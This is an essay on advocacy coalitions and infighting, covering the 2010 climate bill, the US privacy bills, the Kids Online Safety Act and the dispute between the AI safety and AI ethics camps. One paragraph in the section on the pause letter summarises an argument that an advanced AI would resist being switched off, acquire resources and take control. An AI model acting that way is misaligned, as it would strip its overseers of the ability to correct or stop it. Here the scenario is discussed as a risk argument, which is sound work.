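What activists disagree about may matter as much as whether they disagree. Robert Benford's 1993 study of the nuclear disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, sorted its disputes into three kinds: what caused the problem, what to do about it, and how to present the cause to the public. In the 1980s, for example, local groups that all opposed the arms race disagreed about whether to campaign on its underlying causes. The AI camps have had all three kinds of dispute. Disputes over presentation should be the easiest to tolerate, since two groups can take different messages to different audiences and still back the same bill. But a study of one movement in one city can't show how much any of these disputes affects legislation.

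Diversity within a movement can even be an advantage. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, used records of 292 national Black organisations active between 1955 and 1988, which listed 23 different goals and 51 kinds of activity. For each year they calculated a diversity index,

S = 1 − (P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²),

where each P is the share of organisations in one category. The index gives the chance that two organisations picked at random fall into different categories. If every organisation litigates, it is 0. If half litigate and half lobby, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5.

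The movement was more likely to get the policy changes it wanted in years when it used a wider range of tactics. A wider range of goals led to more protests. The study therefore supports dividing up the work more than pursuing many aims at once. It does not measure hostility, though, and organisations can differ in tactics and goals without attacking one another.

### Do coalitions win?

Most attempts to change policy fail, regardless of who joins them. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly selected lobbying issues in Washington between 1999 and 2002. After four years, policy had not changed at all on about six in ten of them. Hojnacki, Leech and Summary (2011) summarised the study as showing that interest groups' resources do not predict outcomes very reliably, but added that inequality may matter earlier, when groups choose which problems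 to lobby on.

The first studies of coalitions found that groups lobbying in coalitions did no better than others, or did slightly worse. Later researchers looked at who was in the coalition and got more positive results. In a 2012 study of federal rulemaking, the process by which agencies turn statutes into detailed regulations, Nelson and Yackee found that coalitions had influence when they showed a consensus and included members who could supply technical information. Haeder and Yackee similarly expected lobbying of the White House office that reviews draft regulations to work best if groups agreed with one another.

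Junk studied 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and compared those that united different kinds of interest with those whose members were alike. The more diverse coalitions were more successful on salient issues, meaning those that received a lot of attention from lobbyists, but less successful on issues that received little.

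Her explanation is that when many organisations are watching, policymakers worry about the political consequences of a decision without broad support, so they value evidence of that support. She adds that heavy outside pressure gives the members of a mixed coalition a reason to settle their differences and work efficiently. On an issue that few organisations follow, neither effect applies, and the coalition has the difficulties of cooperating without these benefits. If the same holds in the United States, an alliance of unions, parents' groups and safety researchers would be well suited to a fight over preemption, which hundreds of organisations are following. The same alliance might be a hindrance in negotiations over the wording of a technical standard for audits.

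Evidence from Congress also suggests that a coalition's diversity matters more than its size. The political scientist Geoff Lorenz analysed more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, using records of which interest groups had publicly supported or opposed each one, to see which bills got committee consideration, the stage at which most legislation dies. He wrote in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that committee chairs tended to take up bills whose supporters came from many industries and causes. Other things being equal, larger coalitions did worse than smaller ones. The supporters' campaign contributions made almost no difference.

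Lorenz reasons that a committee has little time and its chair doesn't want to waste it on a bill that will fail later. Support from varied groups is a sign that the bill can attract varied legislators, partly because the groups have ties to different districts. He also drew on Robin Phinney's book about unlikely allies in American social policy. *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) suggests that diverse coalitions deliver a more persuasive message. The pattern was stronger when different parties controlled different branches of government, since a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people.

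For example, Lorenz compared two Republican priorities from 2017. The opponents of the bill to replace the Affordable Care Act were much more diverse than its supporters, and the bill failed. The opponents of that year's tax cuts outnumbered the supporters but were less diverse, and the tax cuts passed. The different outcomes could also be because Republicans find it easier to agree on tax cuts than on health care. For AI groups, the more useful lesson is that a letter signed by a hundred similar organisations may impress a committee chair less than one signed by ten that rarely agree. Even if the committee approves a bill, it is still far from being passed.

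Agencies also seem to respond to diversity in coalitions. Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) examined nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. An agency must publish a draft rule, accept public comments and respond to them in the final version. Groups that lobby together sign the same comment, which gives researchers a written record of each coalition. Dwidar measured influence by how much language a comment shared with the final rule. Agencies often copy a suggested change word for word, as she explained on the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). This measure may overstate influence, since an agency may have been about to adopt the same wording anyway.

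Dwidar found that agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, such as a company like Sony working with a civil liberties group. Coalitions that were only bipartisan, or were dominated by business, had no such advantage. Larger and richer coalitions had more influence, in contrast to Lorenz's results for Congress. Unions and businesses were the least active coalition builders in her sample, while advocacy groups and other non-profits were the most active.

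A second study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021), covers how groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor lobby for members who face more than one disadvantage. The groups did more of this lobbying in coalitions. The results suggest that having diverse partners and money made them influential, but that working in a coalition did not do so by itself.

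Dwidar found that coalitions had more influence over rules that attracted little attention, while Junk found that diverse coalitions did worse than uniform ones on such low-salience issues. The results may appear to disagree because Dwidar's concerns how much coalitions achieve in general, while Junk's compares types of coalition. The officials also differ. An agency has to answer comments even if nobody else is watching, and it may have few other sources of advice on an obscure rule, whereas a politician can ignore an obscure issue without consequence. AI groups that win a statute may therefore still benefit from a broad coalition when the agency writes the rules, even after public attention has faded.

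### Whether extremists help moderates

Some of the fiercest arguments within movements are about more extreme allies. The radical flank effect is how a movement's extreme wing helps or harms its moderate wing. Extremists might make moderates look reasonable, or they might discredit everyone associated with the cause.

The standard example of radical groups helping a moderate one is again the NAACP, which many white Southern officials of the 1950s considered intolerably radical. After younger organisations began sit-ins and other direct action in the early 1960s, it looked moderate by comparison, and contributions to it rose tenfold over the next several years. Officials also had a new reason to negotiate with it, though much else in American politics changed that decade. Zald and McCarthy pointed out that groups officials refuse to deal with tend to accuse the favoured ones of selling out.

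Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had a radical or moderate agenda and, separately, whether it used radical or moderate tactics.

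The first experiment dealt with animal rights. The radical agenda was to end all use of animals for food, and the moderate agenda was to improve conditions on factory farms. Activists with radical tactics blocked offices and threw animal blood and entrails onto streets and delivery trucks, and some advocated violence. Those with moderate tactics held marches and teach-ins. The second experiment, which the researchers preregistered, dealt with the climate movement. Its radicals damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

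| Rating of the moderate group | Movement | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Identification | Animal rights | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Support | Climate | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Identification | Climate | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Willingness to act | Climate | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one by about 0.14 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. Participants saw the moderate group as less extreme by contrast, identified with it more, and so supported it more. Their support for climate policy and animal welfare in general did not fall. But in the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99.

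A radical agenda had almost no such effect. In the climate experiment, it made no significant difference to any rating of the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want. If that is right, protest groups that demand a halt to AI but only march and hold signs will do little to make other advocates look moderate, and won't do much harm either.

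The experiments were arguably more likely to find help than harm, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledged. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison. In ordinary life, people may hear about a violent protest and a moderate petition months apart and vaguely connect them. No opponent told participants that the groups were the same, as an industry lobbyist would. The experiments also measured public opinion, which lawmakers often ignore.

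### Why cause is hard to establish

Most of this research compares united campaigns with divided ones, but unity may be a result of success. Zald and McCarthy wrote that alliances often form when organisations expect to win, because money is then easy to raise and they don't worry about their survival. Groups that are losing have more reason to quarrel. Studies of radical flanks face a similar problem. Simpson and colleagues noted that activists may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is gaining support, which would make it look as though the radicals had caused the gain.

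Popularity can also produce both unity and success, because a bill that most voters like is easy for advocates to endorse and for legislators to vote for. The following table describes 100 invented bills, 40 popular and 60 unpopular. Half of the popular bills and a tenth of the unpopular ones pass, regardless of what advocates do.

| Bills | Advocates | Number | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
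| Popular | United | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Popular | Divided | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Unpopular | United | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Unpopular | Divided | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All | United | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All | Divided | 60 | 10 | 17% |

Unity has no effect on a bill's chances here. But because advocates tend to unite behind popular bills, someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that it more than doubles them. The studies of diverse coalitions are open to the same objection. Lorenz argues that committee chairs treat a varied list of supporters as a sign that a bill can pass. If so, the list may reflect support that already existed.

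Researchers can control for a bill's popularity, but this can hide the effect of unity. If a united campaign wins public support and that support gets the bill passed, a researcher who adjusts for popularity would wrongly report that unity had no effect. The bill's content also complicates the comparison. Advocates may unite only after dropping the parts that the industry opposes, and a weaker bill is easier to pass. Some of them would consider its passage a defeat.

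Failure is so common that we can learn little from it alone, and this applies to the stalled AI bills that Arnold and Toner cited. After a famous defeat, such as that of the 2010 climate bill, people look for quarrels and can nearly always find some. They don't look as hard for quarrels behind a bill that passed.

Timing can help to separate these explanations. A split cannot have lost a bill votes that were already gone, so it is a more plausible cause if it began while the bill still had a majority. Stronger evidence would be legislators whose votes the bill needed, and who had been ready to support it but changed their minds when the advocates fell out. Their explanations need checking against what else happened that week, because a legislator whom the industry had already persuaded could use the quarrel as an excuse.

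## Two earlier splits: the 2010 climate bill and the privacy bills of 2022 to 2024

In 2009 and 2010, American environmental groups disagreed over a climate bill that gave polluting companies much of what they had asked for. Privacy and civil rights groups disagreed in a similar way between 2022 and 2024 over bills that would have created national privacy rights and overridden many state laws. None of these bills became law. In each case, advocates were offered a bargain, as they are now over state AI laws, and some thought it required them to concede too much.

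### The climate bargain and its critics

The climate bargain came from the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of companies and large environmental groups launched in 2007. Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) drew on more than 75 interviews for their history of the coalition, *The Too Polite Revolution*. By the end of 2008, USCAP had 32 members, including electric utilities, oil refiners and carmakers. Five were environmental groups, among them the Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The companies expected Congress to pass a climate law and wanted to help write it. They also hoped to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating greenhouse gases under existing law.

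USCAP proposed a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lowers the limit over time. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. Congress had adopted this method against acid rain in 1990 with a Republican president's support, and it cost less than expected.

The House passed a cap-and-trade bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The bill, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, so it would have failed without the eight Republicans who voted for it.

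Several environmental groups wanted the bill to fail. In May, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Public Citizen and twelve other groups issued a joint statement, *Missed Opportunity as Climate Bill Moves out of House Committee* (Friends of the Earth, 2009). Before the floor vote, Greenpeace called on Congress to reject the bill. It objected to the weak targets, to subsidies for coal and nuclear power, and above all to offsets, which let a polluter pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making its own. The Sierra Club, which was not in USCAP, backed the bill as a first step. In August, more than 300 religious, human rights and environmental groups wrote to senators asking them to make the bill much stronger, but not to reject it, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *300+ Groups Ask Senate for Stronger Climate Bill* (2009).

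The bill lost few House votes because of these critics. The Nation's *House Passes “Weak” Climate Change Bill* reported that most of the 44 Democrats who voted no were moderates and conservatives from rural areas. Dennis Kucinich of Ohio was an exception and gave reasons close to Greenpeace's. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009) likewise attributed the Democratic no votes largely to farming and to states that depend on coal.

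The bill needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a procedure that lets a minority block a vote. The table shows what advocates did alongside what was happening to those votes.

| Date | In Congress | Among advocates |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Conservative Tea Party protesters confront Democrats at public meetings | More than 300 groups ask for a stronger bill |
| November 2009 | Republicans boycott a Senate committee vote; the bill passes 11 to 1 | Large environmental groups support it |
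| December 2009 | Senators Cantwell and Collins introduce a rival bill | Large groups reject it; some smaller ones support it |
| January 2010 | Democrats lose a Massachusetts seat and with it their 60th vote | |
| February 2010 | | BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar leave USCAP |
| April 2010 | Lindsey Graham, the only Republican negotiating a bill, walks out | |
| May 2010 | Senators Kerry and Lieberman publish a draft with no Republican sponsor | 1Sky, a grassroots coalition, opposes it |
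| July 2010 | Senate Democrats give up | |

In the fight over the rival bill, the large groups were the ones who refused to compromise. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, wanted to auction every permit and return money to the public, on average about $1,100 a year for a family of four. Their bill was 39 pages long, while Waxman-Markey was more than 1,400. 1Sky's co-founder Betsy Taylor recalled that when the group looked at the idea in 2008, the head of the Environmental Defense Fund told her that supporting it "would be a disaster". Congressional staffers told Bartosiewicz and Miley that by rejecting the Cantwell-Collins bill outright, the large groups had missed a chance to engage four wavering Democrats. (The Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned their history, had supported the idea behind the bill, though it gave them full editorial freedom.) But after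 January 2010, a bill with Collins as its only Republican supporter would have needed the vote of every Democrat in the Senate, including those from coal states.

1Sky had 643 partner organisations and volunteers in 29 states, on revenue of about $5 million over three years. Most large funders turned it down. Taylor said one told her, "I don't believe grassroots make any difference." After Graham had withdrawn from the effort, the coalition opposed the Kerry-Lieberman draft because it would have taken away the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases.

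### Skocpol's diagnosis and the replies

In the best-known explanation of the defeat, Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, attributed much of it to how environmentalists organised. Her *Naming the Problem* (2013) compared the climate campaign with the one for health care reform, which got a law through the same Congress. She argued that USCAP had bet on a bargain among insiders when the Republican Party was moving too far right for any bargain to hold. Its environmental members assumed that companies could deliver Republican votes, but the companies couldn't.

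She also thought the bargaining was lopsided. A company could negotiate for favourable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no such fallback and needed an agreement. Once they made a concession, they had to defend it, so they kept conceding.

In the health campaign, a coalition of unions and community groups called Health Care for America Now stood between the insiders and the left. It spent $47 million over two years on a network that reached into most states. It demanded a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose over a private one. When that demand became hopeless early in 2010, the coalition dropped it and kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill. The climate bill had no such group. In spring 2010, USCAP's members were defending their compromise, groups to their left were attacking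 it, and the movement, Skocpol wrote, did not come together "to push for anything at all". She added that the critics on the left never asked whether they should have helped pass a basic bill and strengthened it later.

Environmentalists answered her at once. Some of their replies are plainly self-interested, but they expose a weakness in the comparison with health care.

Skocpol had dismissed the recession as an explanation because health reform passed during the same slump, but the slump may have hurt the climate bill more. Loewentheil (2013) argued in *The Past and Future Politics of U.S. Environmental Reforms* that it made people more sensitive to energy prices, which made opponents' scare campaigns more effective. Time magazine's reply similarly argued that health insurance addresses people's fear of losing a job, whereas a carbon cap would have raised their energy bills.

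The filibuster divided the two sides more sharply. Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, argued in Grist, an environmental magazine, that the worst mistake was not using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only 51 votes. Harry Reid, the Senate's Democratic leader, had raised the possibility in March 2009, but the heads of Duke Energy and the Environmental Defense Fund, both USCAP members, talked him out of it. Skocpol replied, also in Grist, that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. If so, Reid probably could not have found 51 votes for using the procedure even if they had not dissuaded him.

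Skocpol and her critics largely agree about party polarisation. Six Republican senators had voted for a cap-and-trade bill in 2003, and in 2010 none would. David Roberts, who covered the fight for Grist, thought the bill failed mainly because the Republican Party had radicalised, though he also believed it would have passed without the filibuster or with a better-timed recession. Skocpol and her critics disagree about whether a better-organised movement could have overcome the Republican opposition. Time's reply pointed out that health reform could pass with Democratic votes alone, while several Democrats from coal and oil states were never going to vote for a carbon cap. It also found no evidence in Skocpol's report that Health Care for America Now had changed a single vote. Skocpol conceded that the Washington insiders she interviewed played down the coalition's work.

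Industry lobbying is another rival explanation, and researchers have estimated its effect. *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) combined lobbying records with forecasts of how the bill would change the value of listed companies. It found that firms expecting to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than firms expecting to gain, even though the firms expecting to gain spent more. According to the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent. Both figures are model estimates, and anyone who thinks the bill never had 60 votes in the Senate will find them high.

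Division among environmentalists seems to have played little part in the Senate defeat. The bill lacked votes from Republicans and from Democrats in coal and oil states, and the stronger bill that Greenpeace wanted would not have won over either group. Environmentalist critics of the bill were also loudest before the House vote, and the House passed it.

There is one argument that the split mattered more. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, replying to Skocpol in Grist, said that many groups with strong grassroots networks "chose to stay on the sidelines" because the bill did not excite them, and that this did damage. A united movement might have filled some of the town halls that the Tea Party filled in August 2009. But Pooley was defending an organisation accused of ignoring the grassroots, so he had reason to blame the groups that stayed away. The split was also not the only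 reason supporters were quiet that summer, since the large groups did not launch their main field campaign until after the House had voted.

### The first privacy bill: California against a national law

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill, was a different kind of bargain. Democrats had long wanted people to be able to sue companies that misuse their data, and businesses wanted one national rule in place of a growing number of state laws. The bill would have created national rights over personal data, banned discriminatory uses of that data and given people a limited right to sue. In return, it would have overridden most state privacy laws, including California's. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2.

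Most national advocates accepted the trade-off. In a letter published by EPIC (2022), 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer organisations urged House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to bring the bill to a vote. The trade-off appealed to civil rights groups because few states had anything like the bill's protections against algorithmic discrimination.

Californians had more to lose from the federal bill because a 2020 law, which almost 9.4 million of them had voted for, strengthened their privacy rights. Californians for Consumer Privacy (2022) called the bill "a Trojan horse" and asked Congress to make it a minimum standard that states could exceed. The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, and state leaders wanted the same change. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) described the state leaders'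 campaign to amend or block the bill as aggressive.

Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, sided with her state. According to ACA International (2022), her 1 September statement praised the committee for winning consumers the right to seek damages, but said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's law. The Hill's *Pelosi expresses concern about how bipartisan data privacy bill could hinder California* (2022) noted that she did not reject the bill outright and offered to work on a compromise. As Speaker, she decided what the House voted on, and it never voted on this bill.

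A commentary from the time, *Nancy Pelosi Is Blocking Landmark Data Privacy Legislation*, described California and Pelosi as the only obstacle to the bill in the House. Maria Cantwell, by then chair of the Senate committee responsible for privacy, refused to support the bill because she thought its right to sue was too weak, so it could have failed in the Senate even if it had passed the House.

The division among advocates contributed to this defeat but did not decide it. Pelosi had a letter from 48 organisations supporting the bill, but she sided with a few opponents from her own state. She cited only California officials, including Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's privacy agency. Those officials would still have objected to losing their powers even if Californians for Consumer Privacy had endorsed the bill. But the group's opposition made it easier for Pelosi to present her decision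 as a defence of consumers.

A floor would have satisfied California, but it would also have removed the main benefit to businesses and probably lost many of the Republican votes in the 53 to 2 tally. More civility among advocates would not have solved this problem.

### The second privacy bill: what happened in June 2024

Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who now chaired the House committee, tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act. Like its predecessor, it combined preemption with a right to sue. A subcommittee approved a draft in May.

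On 20 June the committee's leaders released a new version that dropped two sections. One would have banned discriminatory uses of data and required companies to assess their algorithms. The other would have let people opt out of having an algorithm make important decisions about them. These sections dealt most directly with AI, and for civil rights groups they were the reason to accept preemption at all.

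Five days later, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union and their allies responded with a joint letter asking the committee to postpone its vote and restore the provisions. Otherwise, they wrote, the bill "should not advance". They complained that nobody had consulted them before making the cuts. Bloomberg Law's *AI Audit Removal From Bill Draft Sparks Civil Rights Worries* (2024) counted 56 signatories. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which had championed privacy legislation for five years, urged members of Congress to vote no, in a statement that the blogger Dissent (2024) reposted.

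The committee was due to vote on 27 June. Five minutes before the session was to start, a Republican aide announced that it had been cancelled, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Civil rights groups took credit for the cancellation in a press release titled *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2024). But the law firm Akin Gump, in *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024), attributed it to Republicans' strong opposition to the right to sue. The Washington Times (2024) reported major resistance from the House's Republican leaders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) welcomed the chance to rewrite both the right to sue and the preemption clause.

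The second account is more convincing. Republican leaders controlled the House floor, so the bill could not have passed against their wishes even if every civil rights group had supported it. They also objected to something the civil rights groups wanted to keep. If the sponsors cut the discrimination provisions to win over their own leadership, they lost the civil rights groups' support without gaining the leadership's.

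The civil rights groups' withdrawal probably still contributed to the bill's failure. A chair who expects to lose Republican votes needs Democratic ones, and Democrats on the committee would have found it hard to vote for a privacy bill that the Leadership Conference opposed. But this was barely infighting, because the groups' dispute was with the bill's sponsors, who had removed the provisions. The groups had been willing to support a version that kept them.

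Preemption was in the bill from the first draft to the last, but the protections that advocates were to get in exchange were removed a week before the vote. Advocates who agree to such a bargain early can hold the other side to it only by threatening to leave.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. It would have placed a duty of care on social media platforms, obliging them to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. Child-safety groups and bereaved parents campaigned for it. Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that platforms would delete lawful material to avoid being sued. Many LGBTQ groups feared that conservative state attorneys general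 would use the duty against any material about gender or sexuality.

In February 2024 the sponsors addressed that fear by leaving enforcement of the duty to the Federal Trade Commission, a national regulator, and tying the duty more closely to design features such as endless scrolling. GLAAD, the Human Rights Campaign, the Trevor Project and several other LGBTQ organisations then dropped their opposition. The main digital rights groups remained opposed because they objected to the duty itself.

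The Senate passed the bill that July by 91 votes to 3, as part of a package with a children's privacy measure. A House committee approved an amended version in September, but Republican leaders, who said they were worried about free speech, never scheduled a floor vote. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Blackburn and Blumenthal reintroduced it in May. In December a House subcommittee approved a version that dropped the duty of care and would have overridden state laws. Many of the parents who had fought for the original bill opposed this version. The bill had not become law by the start of 2026.

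Division among advocates mattered little in the Senate, where the bill passed almost unanimously even though the digital rights groups still opposed it. In the House, it may have contributed a little to the outcome. Republican leaders there also talked about censorship, although they were worried about conservative speech, and large technology companies were also lobbying against the bill.

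## Open letters on AI from 2023 to 2026: who signed and who refused

The best-known quarrel between the AI camps began in March 2023 over an open letter, whereas the environmental and privacy groups had split over bills. Congress was not close to passing a law on AI at the time. Later letters brought some of the opponents together, but many of the people and groups who had objected to the first one still did not sign.

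### The camps before 2023

The two camps grew out of separate academic communities. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the present-harms camp to research on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology, and the safety camp to old problems in control theory and a community that wanted to prevent human extinction.

Safety advocates started out on good terms with the industry. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles for AI research. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads what is now Google DeepMind, all endorsed them. Present-harms researchers had worse relations with the industry. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, lost their jobs within three months of each other, in 2020 and 2021, after a dispute over a paper they had written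 with others on the dangers of large language models.

Several academics tried to bridge the divide early on. In 2018 Seth Baum argued that "presentists" and "futurists" should unite as "societalists", who build AI for society's benefit, instead of arguing with each other. Their shared opponents would be colleagues who pursue AI only for its intellectual interest. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term problems were connected and should not be separated. A year later Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up several questions, including how soon a harm might come, how certain it was and how extreme it would be. Someone can, for example, worry about a harm that is both near and extreme.

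These proposals had little visible effect. In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, said that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". Until a few months earlier, he had thought the two fields were more or less the same thing.

### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm caused by AI. It did not ask for a halt to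 AI research in general.

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed the open letter calling for a pause on AI development. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatures. A few early ones were fakes, including those in the names of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

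The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind the dispute at Google, to support its opening claim that AI poses profound risks. Mitchell and her co-authors objected. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021.

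Three days after the letter came out, Mitchell and her co-authors replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They accepted some of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing, such as worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. That went too far, since the letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs. But the letter did leave out the workers who filter violent material for AI companies, the artists whose work the companies had taken and the migrants whom governments track with AI.

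| Proposal | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training the largest models | For at least six months | No |
| Label synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Hold developers responsible | Liability for harm | Accountability for what their products generate |
| Outside audits | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Disclosure of training data and model design | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Protection for exploited workers | Not mentioned | Yes |

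The best argument for a pause is that some mistakes can't be corrected. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible mind, so engineers can probably build machines that far exceed people in the abilities needed to take control, perhaps within a few years. Almost any goal gives such a machine reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it succeed. If its goal conflicts with human welfare, people may be unable to correct the mistake, and no laboratory has a convincing plan for preventing such a conflict. Häggström admits to uncertainty about nearly every step, but he thinks it reckless to treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

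Gebru and colleagues' best argument is that talk of powerful digital minds shifts blame to AI from the people at particular companies who decide what to build and sell. Such talk also makes the products sound more capable than they are, which is good for business. Regulators can deal with the companies' conduct now, without settling what future systems might do.

They also objected to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp criticize its arithmetic. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a 1 percent chance of it counts as ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, and so outweighs any present injustice. The 1 percent is also a guess rather than a measured frequency. Häggström answers that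 the case for safety doesn't depend on future generations, because an AI that killed everyone in a few years would kill the people reading his essay. He advises other safety advocates to rely on longtermism less.

The letter and the reply were compatible in many respects. The letter blamed a race between companies, and anyone who signed it could have fully accepted the reply's point about responsibility. But the two conflicted on how capable AI would become. The reply called powerful digital minds "imaginary", a claim that has since become much harder to defend, particularly after the AI incidents of summer 2026.

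### What governments did next

No major laboratory paused. In May 2023 a second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton. The executives among them kept building larger models. Häggström, who sympathises with the statement, conceded that they were paying "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead, so the critics had some reason to be suspicious.

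President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave each camp part of what it wanted. For safety groups, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government. For present-harms groups, it directed agencies to address discrimination by AI in areas such as housing and public benefits. It also ordered guidance on watermarking, which the pause letter and the reply had both supported. The order contained no pause and created no new liability. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

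The quarrel did not stop this order, but the letter may not have caused it. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the chatbot's success would have put pressure on any president to act. An executive order also needs no majority in Congress, so Biden could give each camp its own sections without asking them to agree on a text, whereas a bill's sponsors have to find votes for the whole text.

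The institute had also moved closer to its critics' position by then. Days before the order, it and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three policies to address both present and future harms.

### Did the quarrel help the industry?

In 2024 two articles argued that the feud benefited technology companies. One was by Arnold and Toner. The other, Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, was written by a member of the safety community and accused the industry of dividing its critics to defeat them.

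Both articles show that the industry was lobbying hard. Transformer counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta, and a lobbyist for IBM said his company had about ten. Arnold and Toner noted that Senator Chuck Schumer's "AI Insight Forums", a series of meetings for senators, had ended in a document with few concrete recommendations beyond more money for AI. But neither article identifies a bill that lost support because of the feud, so they don't show that the feud helped these lobbyists.

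Transformer's best evidence is a remark by Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who used one camp's argument against the other by urging people to pay attention to current problems rather than "speculative future risks". But companies did not need the feud to dismiss either camp. Arnold and Toner quote an executive who dismissed both camps' concerns, wanting no regulation until AI did some "meaningful harm". They also cite a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists existential risk and tech ethics together under the heading "The Enemy".

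Other examples in Transformer's article count against its thesis. It says that an industry association appeared to have killed an AI bill in Connecticut, but mentions no split among advocates there. Senator Todd Young said he was cautious because he feared constraining innovation, and did not mention infighting among campaigners. The article also reports that the camps often support the same measures once they are proposed, including Biden's order. If so, the insults did not stop the camps from cooperating on specific proposals, at least those that gave each side something.

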